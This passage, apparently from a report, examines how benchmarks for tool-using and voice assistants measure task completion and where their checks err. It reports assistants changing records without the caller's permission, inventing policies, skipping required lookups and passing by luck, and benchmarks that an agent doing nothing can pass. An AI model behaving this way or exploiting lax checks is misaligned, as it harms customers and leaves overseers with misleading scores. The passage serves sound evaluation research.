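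The panel could also influence the ratings. If participants look at the ticks before they judge task effectiveness, their ratings partly reflect the ticks, which raises the correlation between measured progress and ratings. This may account for some of the 0.85 correlation. The results for Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni suggest that participants didn't just copy the panel, but the panel could still have influenced them.

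A live panel can also mislead when its requirements differ from what the person wants. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants that operate a web browser 74 tasks, each requested by simulated users with different personalities. In one task, the original instruction was to send an offer to a freelancer, but the simulated user, an older adult, wanted to confirm a fixed price first. The assistant stopped before sending the offer. The automatic check counted this as a failure, while the simulated user gave it 5 out of 5. A panel based on the original instruction would show "offer sent" as unfinished, which might nudge a cautious person into sending the offer before they were ready. Stops that the user had asked for made up 11.2% of the cases in which an assistant lost points compared with the original instruction.

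### Separating the effects

An experiment could measure the panel's influence on behaviour by hiding it from half of the participants, running the verifier for everyone, and comparing how many steps each group completes. With a standard deviation of 37 points, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference would require about 215 conversations per group, or 430 in total. The HUMANS study had only 284 function-calling conversations, spread over seven models.

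An experimenter could measure the verdict's influence on ratings by showing it to people only after the conversation, when it can no longer affect what they say. Li, Cao and colleagues use this order with their simulated users. At the end of a task, the simulated user rates its satisfaction and states whether it believes the assistant has done the job. If the task involved changing something on a website, the simulated user then sees what changed and rates the assistant again. The difference between the two ratings is the effect of learning what actually happened. For the lamp customer, the first rating would reflect the assistant's announcement, and the second would also reflect the discovery that the refund went to G4.

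The first rating is worth keeping even when the second is better informed, because it can show differences that a panel with every box ticked would hide. Among 646 cases in which the assistant fully completed a task for a simulated user with a personality, 62.7% received the top rating at the end of the task and 25.9% received a 3 or lower. When the request was the original instruction, 84.1% of complete successes received the top rating.

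### Panels for reviewers

A reviewer who reads a finished conversation can't influence it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an interface for this kind of review in *UserToolBench*, a benchmark that tests whether assistants can infer a user's preferences from earlier conversations. Reviewers use the interface to check the benchmark's reference conversations before anyone uses them to grade a model.

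The interface has three panels. The left panel shows a summary of the user's profile and details of the task, the middle shows all the messages, including the results of function calls, and the right shows the available functions with their required arguments. This lets the reviewer judge whether the assistant chose the right function, made up an argument, or should have asked a question first. The only automatic verdict in the description is a warning when a file is unreadable, so reviewers have to form their own opinion.

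This is much more than a customer needs to see, and some of it could do harm if shown. Yin and colleagues hide the sensitive part of each profile by default, even from reviewers. If the lamp shop's panel displayed the full result of every call and the assistant looked up the wrong order, the customer would see a stranger's address. It would be safer to show only the status of each requirement and keep the arguments and results in a log for employees.

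Reviewers choose "Pass" or "Fail", or "Skip" if they can't decide. If an example fails, they can select one of ten types of problem, such as a wrong function, a missing question or a leak of sensitive information, and add a note. A customer's panel also needs a third option. When the shop's software has accepted a return but not yet registered it, "pending" is more accurate than an empty box and gives the customer less reason to request the same return twice.

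## What changes when the conversation is spoken or the user is a real person?

If the lamp customer phones the shop instead of typing, the assistant may mishear "order 17" as "order 70" and look up a stranger's order. It also has to work out when she has finished speaking, and she may hang up before it has registered the return. In tests, the simulated caller also makes mistakes.

### How a misheard word becomes a wrong argument

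Many phone assistants are cascades, in which a speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model reads the text and writes function calls, and a speech synthesiser reads the replies aloud. Other assistants use a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcript. In a cascade, the language model receives only the recogniser's text. If the recogniser writes "D3" when the caller said "G3", the call `return_item(17, [lamp], D3)` matches the transcript but has the wrong argument.

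Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong. One wrong character in a gift card number barely changes this rate but makes the number useless. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured separately how often recognisers got names, dates and codes right. Across seven cascades, this score correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. The language model also matters, since of two cascades with the same recogniser, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

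The researchers also gave the caller a French accent and added café noise. Together, the accent and noise lowered task completion by an average of 19 points in cascades and by no more than about 5 points in speech-to-speech models. They tested only one accent and one kind of noise, and the accented caller also had a different voice, so the size of the effect may differ for other callers.

The assistant can also make mistakes when it speaks. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model, read out only nine digits of a ten-digit number. A caller would then write down a number that doesn't work, even if the records are correct. Bogavelli and colleagues use an audio model to check the recording for such errors.

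Software can compensate for some mishearing. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested phone assistants for a utility company with an identity check that accepts similar-sounding names. Of roughly 1,140 successful calls, 336 depended on this leniency. But the check requires the first letters to match, so it rejects "Kamila" for "Camila". The same leniency would be a bad rule for gift card numbers, because a similar-sounding number may belong to someone else.

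### Corrections, interruptions and other voices

Suppose the customer says, "Send the refund to G4. No, sorry, G3." Some voice systems start preparing an action before the speaker has finished. If the assistant sends its call during the pause after "G4", the refund goes to G4 even though the assistant heard every word correctly.

In their survey of voice assistants, Xu and colleagues use the term *commitment boundary* for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes stored data, a plan or a request that software can execute. This need not be when the caller seems to stop talking. They also distinguish stopping the assistant's speech from cancelling an action it has prepared. A customer who interrupts with "wait" may silence the assistant without cancelling the product return it has prepared.

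To detect a premature call, a verifier needs the time of each write call and the start and end of each utterance. It can then check whether the customer had agreed to the details and finished speaking before the assistant sent the call.

Assistants can also go silent after the customer consents. In five of the seven cascades that Bogavelli and colleagues tested, 52% to 68% of the conversations in which the assistant went silent had a caller turn of fewer than five words just before the silence. Many of those turns began with a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". In the lamp shop, the customer would agree to the return and then hear nothing, and the return would not be registered.

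A voice in the background causes the opposite problem. In Meyer and colleagues' test, the completion rate fell from 38.7% to 8.6% when a television was playing near the caller, and the traces show that assistants answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken. If someone on television said "yes" at the wrong moment, the lamp shop's transcript could show consent that the customer never gave.

### What three phone benchmarks count as completion

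EVA-Bench, from the software company ServiceNow, has 213 scenarios in airline customer service, healthcare HR and IT support. The simulated caller receives a goal, a personality and a decision tree, with rules such as accepting an earlier flight only if it costs less than $200 extra. An attempt completes the task if a hash of the final database matches a hash of the expected one. The exception is the login record, which must contain all the expected entries but may contain others, because a caller can sometimes prove her identity in several valid ways.

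Bogavelli and colleagues also report a stricter accuracy score, which requires the assistant to stay acceptably close to its policy and the available facts, and to pronounce codes and amounts correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of tasks, the highest share, but met the stricter standard in only 47% of attempts. Its estimated chance of meeting it five times in a row was 28%. Common violations across the systems included changing records without the caller's explicit permission and inventing policies.

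VAmoS Energy, a benchmark by Meyer and colleagues from the simulation company Veris AI, consists of 100 calls to a utility's billing line. Each caller makes two to four requests, and the assistant has sixteen tools. Before the assistant can access an account, the caller must give the account number, their full name and one more detail, such as their postal code. The check locks after three failed attempts. The assistant must quote a payment plan before creating it, confirm the email address before switching on paperless billing, and report a declined payment accurately. It must not record a promise to pay later as a payment.

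A call passes if the assistant didn't use or disclose account data before the identity check succeeded, made exactly the expected changes in the right order, and met the remaining requirements, such as stating an amount. A language model checks these conditions against the transcript and the tool results. It doesn't inspect the database directly, so a missing tool result can produce a wrong verdict.

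The first condition held in 99.0% of the calls with a verdict, and the second in 54.8%. The 99.0% is less impressive than it looks because an assistant that never manages to identify the caller also meets the first condition by keeping the account closed. Completion fell from 56.3% with two requests to 23.8% with four, although the longer calls also contained different requests.

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), built by their company, Smallest AI, tests only the language model in a cascaded voice system. Its 490 scenarios cover seven languages and are all in text. A program garbles some of the caller's words or splits a sentence into several messages, as a speech recogniser might. The simulated backend responds to the arguments it receives, so a wrong tracking number produces an error instead of a prepared success message.

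Half of this benchmark's score covers the task, including the right calls, arguments, order and resulting state, and the other half covers how the conversation went. The benchmark has no single definition of completion. Six of the seven models earned 82% to 89% of the points for choosing the right function, but only 42% to 73% of the points for reaching the state the caller had asked for. Some models also left the caller in silence. GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 function calls without saying anything.

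| | EVA-Bench | VAmoS Energy | MTVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 12 complete voice assistants | 14 complete voice assistants | 7 language models |
| Attempts per system | 213 tasks, five times each | 100 tasks, three times each | 490 tasks, once each |
| Main measure | Final database matches the expected one | All three conditions hold | Points for task and conversation |
| Lowest and highest result | 34% and 74% | 17.3% and 44.7% | 33.4 and 73.9 out of 100 |

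The results in the last row aren't comparable, since the tasks and measures differ. MTVA-Bench also provides little evidence about mishearing, because only 53 of its scenarios contain garbled or split input.

### When is the call over?

EVA-Bench gives its caller detailed instructions for ending a call. The caller must wait for an actual outcome, such as a booking reference, and not just a statement like "I'll book that now." If it's unclear whether the assistant has finished, the caller has to ask. It must also never hang up in a turn where it gives information or approval. Under these rules, the lamp shop customer couldn't say "Yes, go ahead, goodbye" and leave before the assistant could call `return_item`.

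These instructions protect the assistant from unfair failures, but they may also make the results too optimistic. A real customer might well hang up after hearing "I'm processing that", or may stay on the line but never ask whether the return went through. A caller who insists on an outcome gives the assistant an extra reminder, much like the verification panel in the HUMANS study.

In MTVA-Bench, a call ends when a tool for ending it succeeds, when the caller decides it is over, or after thirty caller turns. If the lamp shop's `transfer_to_human` fails because no employee is free, the conversation continues, and the assistant has to explain the problem or find another solution. Mishra and colleagues require the tool to succeed because ending the call at the attempt would count failures as completions.

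How a tester handles an unfinished call should also depend on what ended it. Bogavelli and colleagues score the conversation if the assistant stops responding, but rerun it if the connection breaks. Treating all unfinished calls alike would either blame the assistant for network faults or excuse it for going silent.

Even a caller who waits for an outcome can't tell whether it actually happened. In VAmoS Energy, the simulated caller said its goal was met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls (54.2%) failed the check.

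### When the simulated caller makes the mistake

A simulator can cause an assistant to pass or fail wrongly. If the simulated lamp customer mentions G3 before the assistant asks about the refund, an assistant that would never have asked can still pass. If the simulator forgets G3, even a careful assistant may not be able to reach the expected state. Hanging up early usually makes a correct attempt fail, but it can let an assistant pass that was about to wrongly return the rug.

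Bogavelli and colleagues use a language model to look for such errors before scoring, and repeat any conversation that contains one. In a check of four systems, 12.0% of attempts needed repeating. Among 714 attempts flagged for the caller's behaviour, the caller ended the call too early in 64%, broke its decision tree in 53% and left out necessary information in 29%. Many attempts contained more than one error.

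Meyer and colleagues instead removed affected calls from the results. Of 4,200 calls, they excluded 305 because the caller didn't follow its instructions, 60 because the verdict was wrong and 37 because the platform lost the session. They excluded passes as well as failures, since a caller who skips a request or supplies an answer makes the task easier. After these exclusions, overall completion rose from 27.2% to 29.1%.

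The exclusions made a bigger difference for Vapi. It uttered filler phrases while a tool was running, and the simulated caller often hung up despite its instructions to wait. Removing 85 calls with caller errors, along with five others, raised Vapi's completion rate from 14.7% to 20.5% and moved it from last place to eleventh. Removing the hang-ups is defensible because the caller broke a rule. But excluding or repeating such calls can hide a weakness in the assistant, since its own phrases triggered the hang-ups and some real people might also lose patience.

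### Simulated and human users on the same tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) compared human and simulated users directly. The conversations were typed, so speech recognition was not involved. The assistant was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The tasks came from τ-bench's retail domain and were scored with its usual check of the final database and required information.

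The researchers first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. The roughly 340 participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each received four tasks. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and a ninth had 22.

American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, while the simulated user succeeded on 50.0% of attempts at the same 18 tasks. The averages are close, but they conceal larger differences in both directions. On the tasks where the simulated user had never succeeded, Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, they managed only 39.0%. To summarise such gaps, Seshadri and colleagues calculate

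calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the human and simulated success rates at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For the American participants, the result was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so new simulated attempts might also have done better than 0%. This selection effect explains the drop from 60% to 39% less convincingly, though each level contains only three tasks.

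The simulator also represented some groups better than others. The table shows participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

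The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Within the United States, across all ages, speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%. This difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

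The assistant's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant was 67.0% when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that switched simulators could therefore see an apparent improvement of almost nine percentage points without changing its assistant.

Simulated customers were also more polite than people, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9%. They asked questions about twice as often. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its success rate on the 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%.

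Finally, the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who had caused the failure.

| Source of the failure | Human user | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Assistant | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The 45.2% in the human column is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o would satisfy real shoppers, because the participants were following written instructions for invented customers. If a participant overlooked the instruction to use G3, the attempt failed even if the assistant did exactly what the participant had asked. Real customers also forget things, but they don't have to learn what they want from a task card.

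### Why testers still use simulators

Cost is the most obvious reason. Bogavelli and colleagues scored 1,875 conversations per assistant, or 22,500 in total. The conversations last four to five minutes on average. At the HUMANS study's maximum payment of $4 per conversation, paying participants alone would have cost $90,000. A developer who changes the assistant every week can't recruit that many people each time.

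Simulators also make comparisons fairer. For each task, Meyer and colleagues gave all fourteen assistants the same callers, moods and background noises. Unlike a person, a simulator can repeat a task with no memory of the previous attempt. A simulator may also be easier to hold to the single fixed goal that a final-state check needs.

These advantages are strongest when a developer compares two versions of an assistant, but they don't make the absolute success rate accurate. Seven reviewers judged 50 of the EVA-Bench conversations and found the simulated caller realistic, natural-sounding and faithful to its goal in all of them. Even so, realistic simulated conversations can produce different success rates from human ones. Seshadri and colleagues recommend testing with several simulators and, where possible, comparing the results with those from a diverse group of people. A shop could use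 simulators for frequent tests and a smaller human study to find out how far the simulated results are off.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Suppose a simulated caller's instructions give G3 as the card for a refund, but the refund goes to another card. The tester can follow the card number through the records and look for the first place where it changes.

| First mismatch | Likely source | Records needed |
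|---|---|---|
| The instructions say G3, but the caller's text says G4 | Simulated user | Instructions and the text the simulator meant to say |
| The caller's text says G3, but the audio sounds like "D3" | Simulator's voice | That text and the caller's recording |
| The audio says "G3", but the transcript says D3 | Speech recogniser | Recording and the recogniser's transcript |
| The transcript says G3, but the call contains G4 | Assistant's language model | Transcript and function call |
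| The call contains G3, but the database shows G4 | Shop's software | Call, result, and database before and after |

EVA-Bench combines three logs for this purpose. The assistant's log contains the speech recogniser's transcript, the function calls and their results. The speech software's log records detailed events and the assistant's intended words. The simulator's log contains the caller's intended words, a transcript of the assistant's audio, and the times when each side started and stopped speaking. Tracing is simpler in MTVA-Bench because the program that garbles the caller's words saves both the original and the altered text.

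Errors in speech-to-speech models are harder to diagnose. Without a separate transcript, a tester who finds G4 in the function call can't easily tell whether the model misheard the number or heard it correctly and then used the wrong one.

The first mismatch also doesn't show who should have prevented the failure. If the recogniser writes "D3" and the assistant reads this back before asking for consent, the customer can correct it. The lamp shop's policy already requires this readback, and an assistant that skips it shares the blame. For the same reason, Mishra and colleagues expect the language model to notice and repair garbled input instead of treating it as an excuse.

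The logs can also be wrong. They come from separate programs, and Bogavelli and colleagues found that events sometimes arrive late or go missing, especially around interruptions. In Meyer and colleagues' audit, outdated interruption markers were the most common cause of wrongly failed calls, affecting 17 calls.

The first row of the table doesn't apply to a real customer, because nobody has written down what she wants. If the recording contains "G4" and she later says she meant G3, the shop can show that the recogniser transcribed her correctly, but not what she intended. A recording of the assistant reading back "gift card G4" and the customer saying yes at least shows that she had a chance to correct it.

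## How often do automatic checks pass failures or fail successes?

A *false pass* is a failed attempt that a check accepts, and a *false fail* is a successful attempt that a check rejects. False passes could lead the lamp shop to launch an assistant that sends refunds to the wrong gift card. False fails could lead it to reject a good assistant, or to spend weeks looking for a mistake the assistant never made. People have to read the traces and compare their verdicts with the check's to find either kind.

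### An audit of four benchmarks

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published a comparison of expert and benchmark verdicts on 496 attempts from four benchmarks. Three experts read the user's request, the function calls and their results, the changes to the records and the final response. The experts' verdict differed from the benchmark's in 92 cases, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it decides | Attempts reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
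|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (retail) | Database comparison and checks on the conversation | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model checks the answer against expected claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Call matching and state comparison | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model judges the attempt | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Fixed rules weren't consistently more accurate than a language model judge. τ²-bench had the lowest error rate and LiveMCPBench the highest, but BFCL's rules had a higher error rate than MCP-Atlas's model judge.

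These rates are rough. With 11 errors in 112 attempts, the true rate for τ²-bench could plausibly be between 6% and 17%. The audit also used only one assistant per benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. A flaw in a check causes a wrong verdict only when an assistant does something that triggers it, so another model might have produced more or fewer errors.

The audit reports the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, which had eight false fails and three false passes. These partly cancel out, so the overall score was too low by five attempts, or about 4.5 percentage points, but a developer who reads the failed attempts one by one still has to deal with all eight false fails. False passes may be more common in other samples. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) includes 120 attempts labeled by people. In 53 of them the assistant had made the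 wrong decision about changing the records, and τ²-bench's own scoring passed 13 of those.

Human verdicts aren't perfect either. Im's two annotators, working separately, agreed on whether the assistant had handled the task correctly in 84% of attempts. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often their experts agreed before discussing their differences. Their experts passed an attempt if it achieved the user's objective, whereas τ²-bench expects the assistant to follow the policy even when the customer wants something else. Some of the 11 disagreements could therefore be about what counts as success.

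### How a check reaches the wrong verdict

The table shows how common faults in a check would affect the lamp task.

| Fault in the check | Lamp example (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It compares fields that don't matter | The assistant's staff note lacks a full stop that the reference note has | False fail |
| It allows only one of several valid outcomes | The customer accepts either gift card, but the reference has only G3 | False fail |
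| It decides too early | It fails the attempt before the assistant can cancel a mistaken return of the rug | False fail, if only the final result matters |
| The reference answer is wrong | The author wrote G4 instead of G3 | False fail for G3, false pass for G4 |
| It searches for exact text | It looks for "40", so it rejects "forty dollars" but accepts "I can't refund the $40" | Either |
| The expected state is the same as the starting state | The lamp hasn't arrived, and the assistant ignores the customer instead of explaining the rule | False pass |
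| It ignores required steps | The assistant never looks up whether the lamp has arrived | False pass, if the steps are part of the task |

Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, 25 of which the checker had failed. In 20 of those failures, the state didn't match the reference. In the other five, the assistant had made no call in a turn where the checker expected one. Some of the 20 mismatches were real failures, such as a missing action. Others came from punctuation, fields unrelated to the request, or a comparison that ended before the assistant could correct itself. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 belonged to each group, so the share of unfair state mismatches is unknown.

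A wrong reference answer is harder to spot, because the check itself works exactly as intended. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the assistant answers $708. It also makes all five expected calls, and the database matches the reference state. The attempt fails because the check searches the assistant's messages for "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer is cancelling. (The audit lists this case under retail although it concerns flights, so its label for the domain may not be exact.)

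Reference calls can contain the same kind of mistake. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task in τ-bench in which the customer wants to pay with the gift card that has the smallest balance, but the reference call charges a different card. The check would have failed an assistant that followed the customer's instruction and could have passed one that charged the wrong card.

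Checks that search for exact text can also produce false passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such checks handle negation and guard against an assistant listing every possible answer. If the lamp customer asks how much she will get back, the reply "$40, $90 or $130, depending on the items" contains the right number but doesn't answer her question.

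In the audit's example of a false pass, a customer asks to return two orders, and the assistant transfers her to an employee without calling the return function. The attempt passes because the unchanged database matches the reference state and nothing else in the scoring requires the return. Searching the trace for the return call could have caught this, but Keren and colleagues point out that the main score omits that kind of check in most tasks.

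Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why the reference state contained no return. The reference was wrong if the policy allowed the return. If it didn't, the transfer may have been reasonable, and the experts may have failed the attempt only because the customer didn't get what she wanted.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Let *p* be the assistant's true success rate, *a* the share of successes that the check rejects, and *b* the share of failures that it accepts. The measured success rate is then

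measured = *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose a check passes 10% of failures and fails 10% of successes. An assistant that succeeds 50% of the time gets the correct score of 50%, even though one verdict in ten is wrong. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 26%. The check underrates the stronger of these two assistants and overrates the weaker one, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56.

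The formula also shows why false fails matter more as models improve. A perfect assistant can score no higher than 1 − *a*, so once the best models get close to that limit, a better model can't get a better score. False passes matter most for weak assistants, because they produce more failures for the check to accept.

### The agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested a program that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The program passed only 6% of the retail tasks.

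The program benefited from tasks in which the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In these tasks the correct final state is the same as the starting state, so a program that gives no response passes, just as one that properly refuses does.

Of the 50 airline tasks, 38% is 19 tasks. An assistant that scores 60% might have passed those 19 by changing nothing, and only 11 (35%) of the 31 tasks that require a change. Another assistant could get the same score by making changes correctly but refusing badly. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately shows the difference. Running an agent that does nothing is also an easy way to find tasks with this problem, because it needs no language model and any pass is suspicious.

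### Repaired versions of τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified. They estimate that errors in the original limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. By this estimate and Zhu and colleagues' result, an agent that did nothing scored only about 32 points lower on the original airline tasks than one that did everything right.

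Some of the reference calls broke the benchmark's policy. In one retail task, they exchanged an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, they gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy requires a change or cancellation first. Other tasks had more than one valid outcome but accepted only one. For example, one task accepted only a booking with no bags, although a booking with three free bags was equally valid. For these tasks, the corrected version lists several acceptable sequences of calls.

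The table shows how three models from 2025 scored before and after the repairs, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last of the three models to first after the tasks were repaired. The original scores were so close that their order could easily have been chance, so they were almost no use for choosing an airline assistant. On the repaired tasks, GPT-5 scored 20 points above Qwen3.

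Some of the improvement comes from clearer instructions for the simulated customer rather than fairer verdicts. Cuadron and colleagues also found that these instructions had lacked necessary details in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the check accepted only one. Clearer instructions make a good assistant less likely to fail by bad luck, but they also make the conversation easier than one with a real customer, who may forget to say which card she means.

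The repairs fixed some, but not all, of the tasks that an assistant could pass by doing nothing. In at least three airline tasks, the original reference contained no calls, and the corrected one requires a cancellation, a change of dates or a new booking. The correction to the $150 certificate had the opposite effect, because the correct result is now to leave the records unchanged. If a test includes requests that the assistant should refuse, comparing databases will pass an assistant that does nothing on those requests, unless it has to record its refusal.

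In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-bench, which included many of Amazon's corrections as well as corrections from users of the benchmark, including several from Anthropic. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the new version changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that the paper had independently identified as having more than one defensible answer.

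The maintainers fixed these seven tasks by changing the customer's instructions or the reference calls, but they left the ambiguous policy as it was. Two tasks depend on the same policy clause, yet the assistant is expected to allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other. A clearer rule would have settled both tasks and helped anyone writing new ones.

Leaving out faulty tasks is simpler than repairing them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50, and Princeton uses the other 26 for its main results. Some of the excluded tasks have the wrong passenger details in the answer key, and others have dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible. Verdicts on the remaining tasks should be more reliable, but each of the 26 counts for almost four percentage points in a single run.

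Scores from the original, Verified, τ³ and Princeton versions aren't comparable, even though people may call all of them "τ-bench airline". A report on an assistant therefore has to include the version as well as the score.

### When the result is right by luck

Suppose the lamp customer writes that her order arrived yesterday, and the assistant registers the return without calling `get_order(17)`. The final state is correct if the order did arrive yesterday, but if she is mistaken or lying, the assistant has broken the shop's policy.

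In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often an assistant reaches the expected final state but skips a lookup it needed to apply the policy. They call these attempts near misses, and counted them in a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks. In their example, a customer says she booked her reservation that morning and asks to cancel it. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. The assistant cancels the reservation without checking the booking date, and the customer turns out to be right.

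To detect near misses, a program first converts the written policy into code that tests whether each write call is allowed. For a cancellation, this code has to look up the reservation's date. The detector then searches the earlier part of the trace for that lookup or another that returned the same information, and doesn't count what the customer said. If it finds neither, the assistant can't have known from the records whether the rule was satisfied.

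Each of six models attempted the 50 tasks four times. The table shows near misses as a share of attempts in which the assistant made at least one write call.

| Model | Attempts with a write call (of 200) | Near misses among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% |

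The 8% to 17% range is a share of attempts, not calls. In all of these attempts, the assistant met the conditions by luck and didn't produce a forbidden result. Whether a near miss is a false pass depends on what the test is for. The customer got the right outcome, but a company that wants to know whether the assistant can resist a dishonest customer should count the attempt as a failure.

The percentages probably understate how common near misses are among passing attempts. Qwen2.5-72b made a write call in 144 of its 200 attempts, but only about 78 attempts passed, so the 144 must include failures. Its roughly 12 near misses were all passing attempts, so they make up at least 15% of the passing attempts.

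The result also depends on the detector. One of the researchers labeled about 400 attempts by hand, and a detector written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all the labels. A detector written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of its warnings were false because it often failed to recognize lookups in the trace. With that detector, the measured near-miss rate across all attempts would have been 17% to 20% instead of 7%. A test for skipped steps therefore needs to be checked against human labels.

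Assistants most often skipped checking whether a new flight was available before they changed a reservation. They also relied on the payment method from the original booking without checking that it was still on the customer's account. The study covers only lookups before write calls, not whether the assistant asked for consent or revealed private information.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual calls and includes only attempts that passed. For a standard assistant without extra safeguards, 25.4% of the successful write calls in airline tasks, 47.6% in retail tasks and none in telecom tasks lacked a required lookup. Guiding the assistant through the whole workflow lowered the airline and retail rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. These figures are higher than those from Rabinovich and colleagues partly because they exclude failed attempts, but the assistants and the rules for required lookups may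 also differ.

A broader definition of a violation gives an even higher rate. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect τ²-bench scores and found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). Many of these violations probably made no difference to the customer. One frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a function in the same message, which the instructions prohibit. Another was doing a sum without the calculator function, as in "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct.

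The 83% therefore can't be read as a rate of false passes. To get a useful number, a tester has to decide which broken rules should fail an attempt. In the lamp shop, an attempt should fail if the assistant doesn't look up the order or wait for the customer's yes, because skipping either step could cost the customer or the shop money. It probably shouldn't fail because the assistant worked out a single price without a calculator.

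### The same assistant with different scores

A benchmark's score can also change from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The 18.9-point spread combines three sources of variation. The assistant behaves differently in each run, so some tasks actually succeed in one run and fail in another. Before each attempt is judged, a language model writes a new list of key points that the assistant should have covered, and this list may be stricter one time than the next. Finally, a language model compares the attempt with the list, and its verdict on a borderline case can change. The evaluation uses the benchmark's human-written steps only if the model fails to produce a list.

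These runs don't show how much each source contributed. To find out, a tester would have to save one set of attempts and score it repeatedly, first with a fixed list of key points and then with a new list each time. Any variation with the fixed list would come from the judge, and any additional variation would come from changing the list.

The assistant's own inconsistency could account for much of the spread. If each task had an independent 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation for 95 tasks would be 4.7 points even with a perfect judge. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which would lower this figure, so the judging or something else that affected many tasks at once probably added to the spread. But with 23 runs, the difference between 4.7 and the observed 5.4 could also be chance.

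The spread between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs, so it overstates how much two runs would typically differ. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two runs of the same assistant would differ by about 6 points on average. A 3-point lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one assistant is better than another.

### Tool-Veritas

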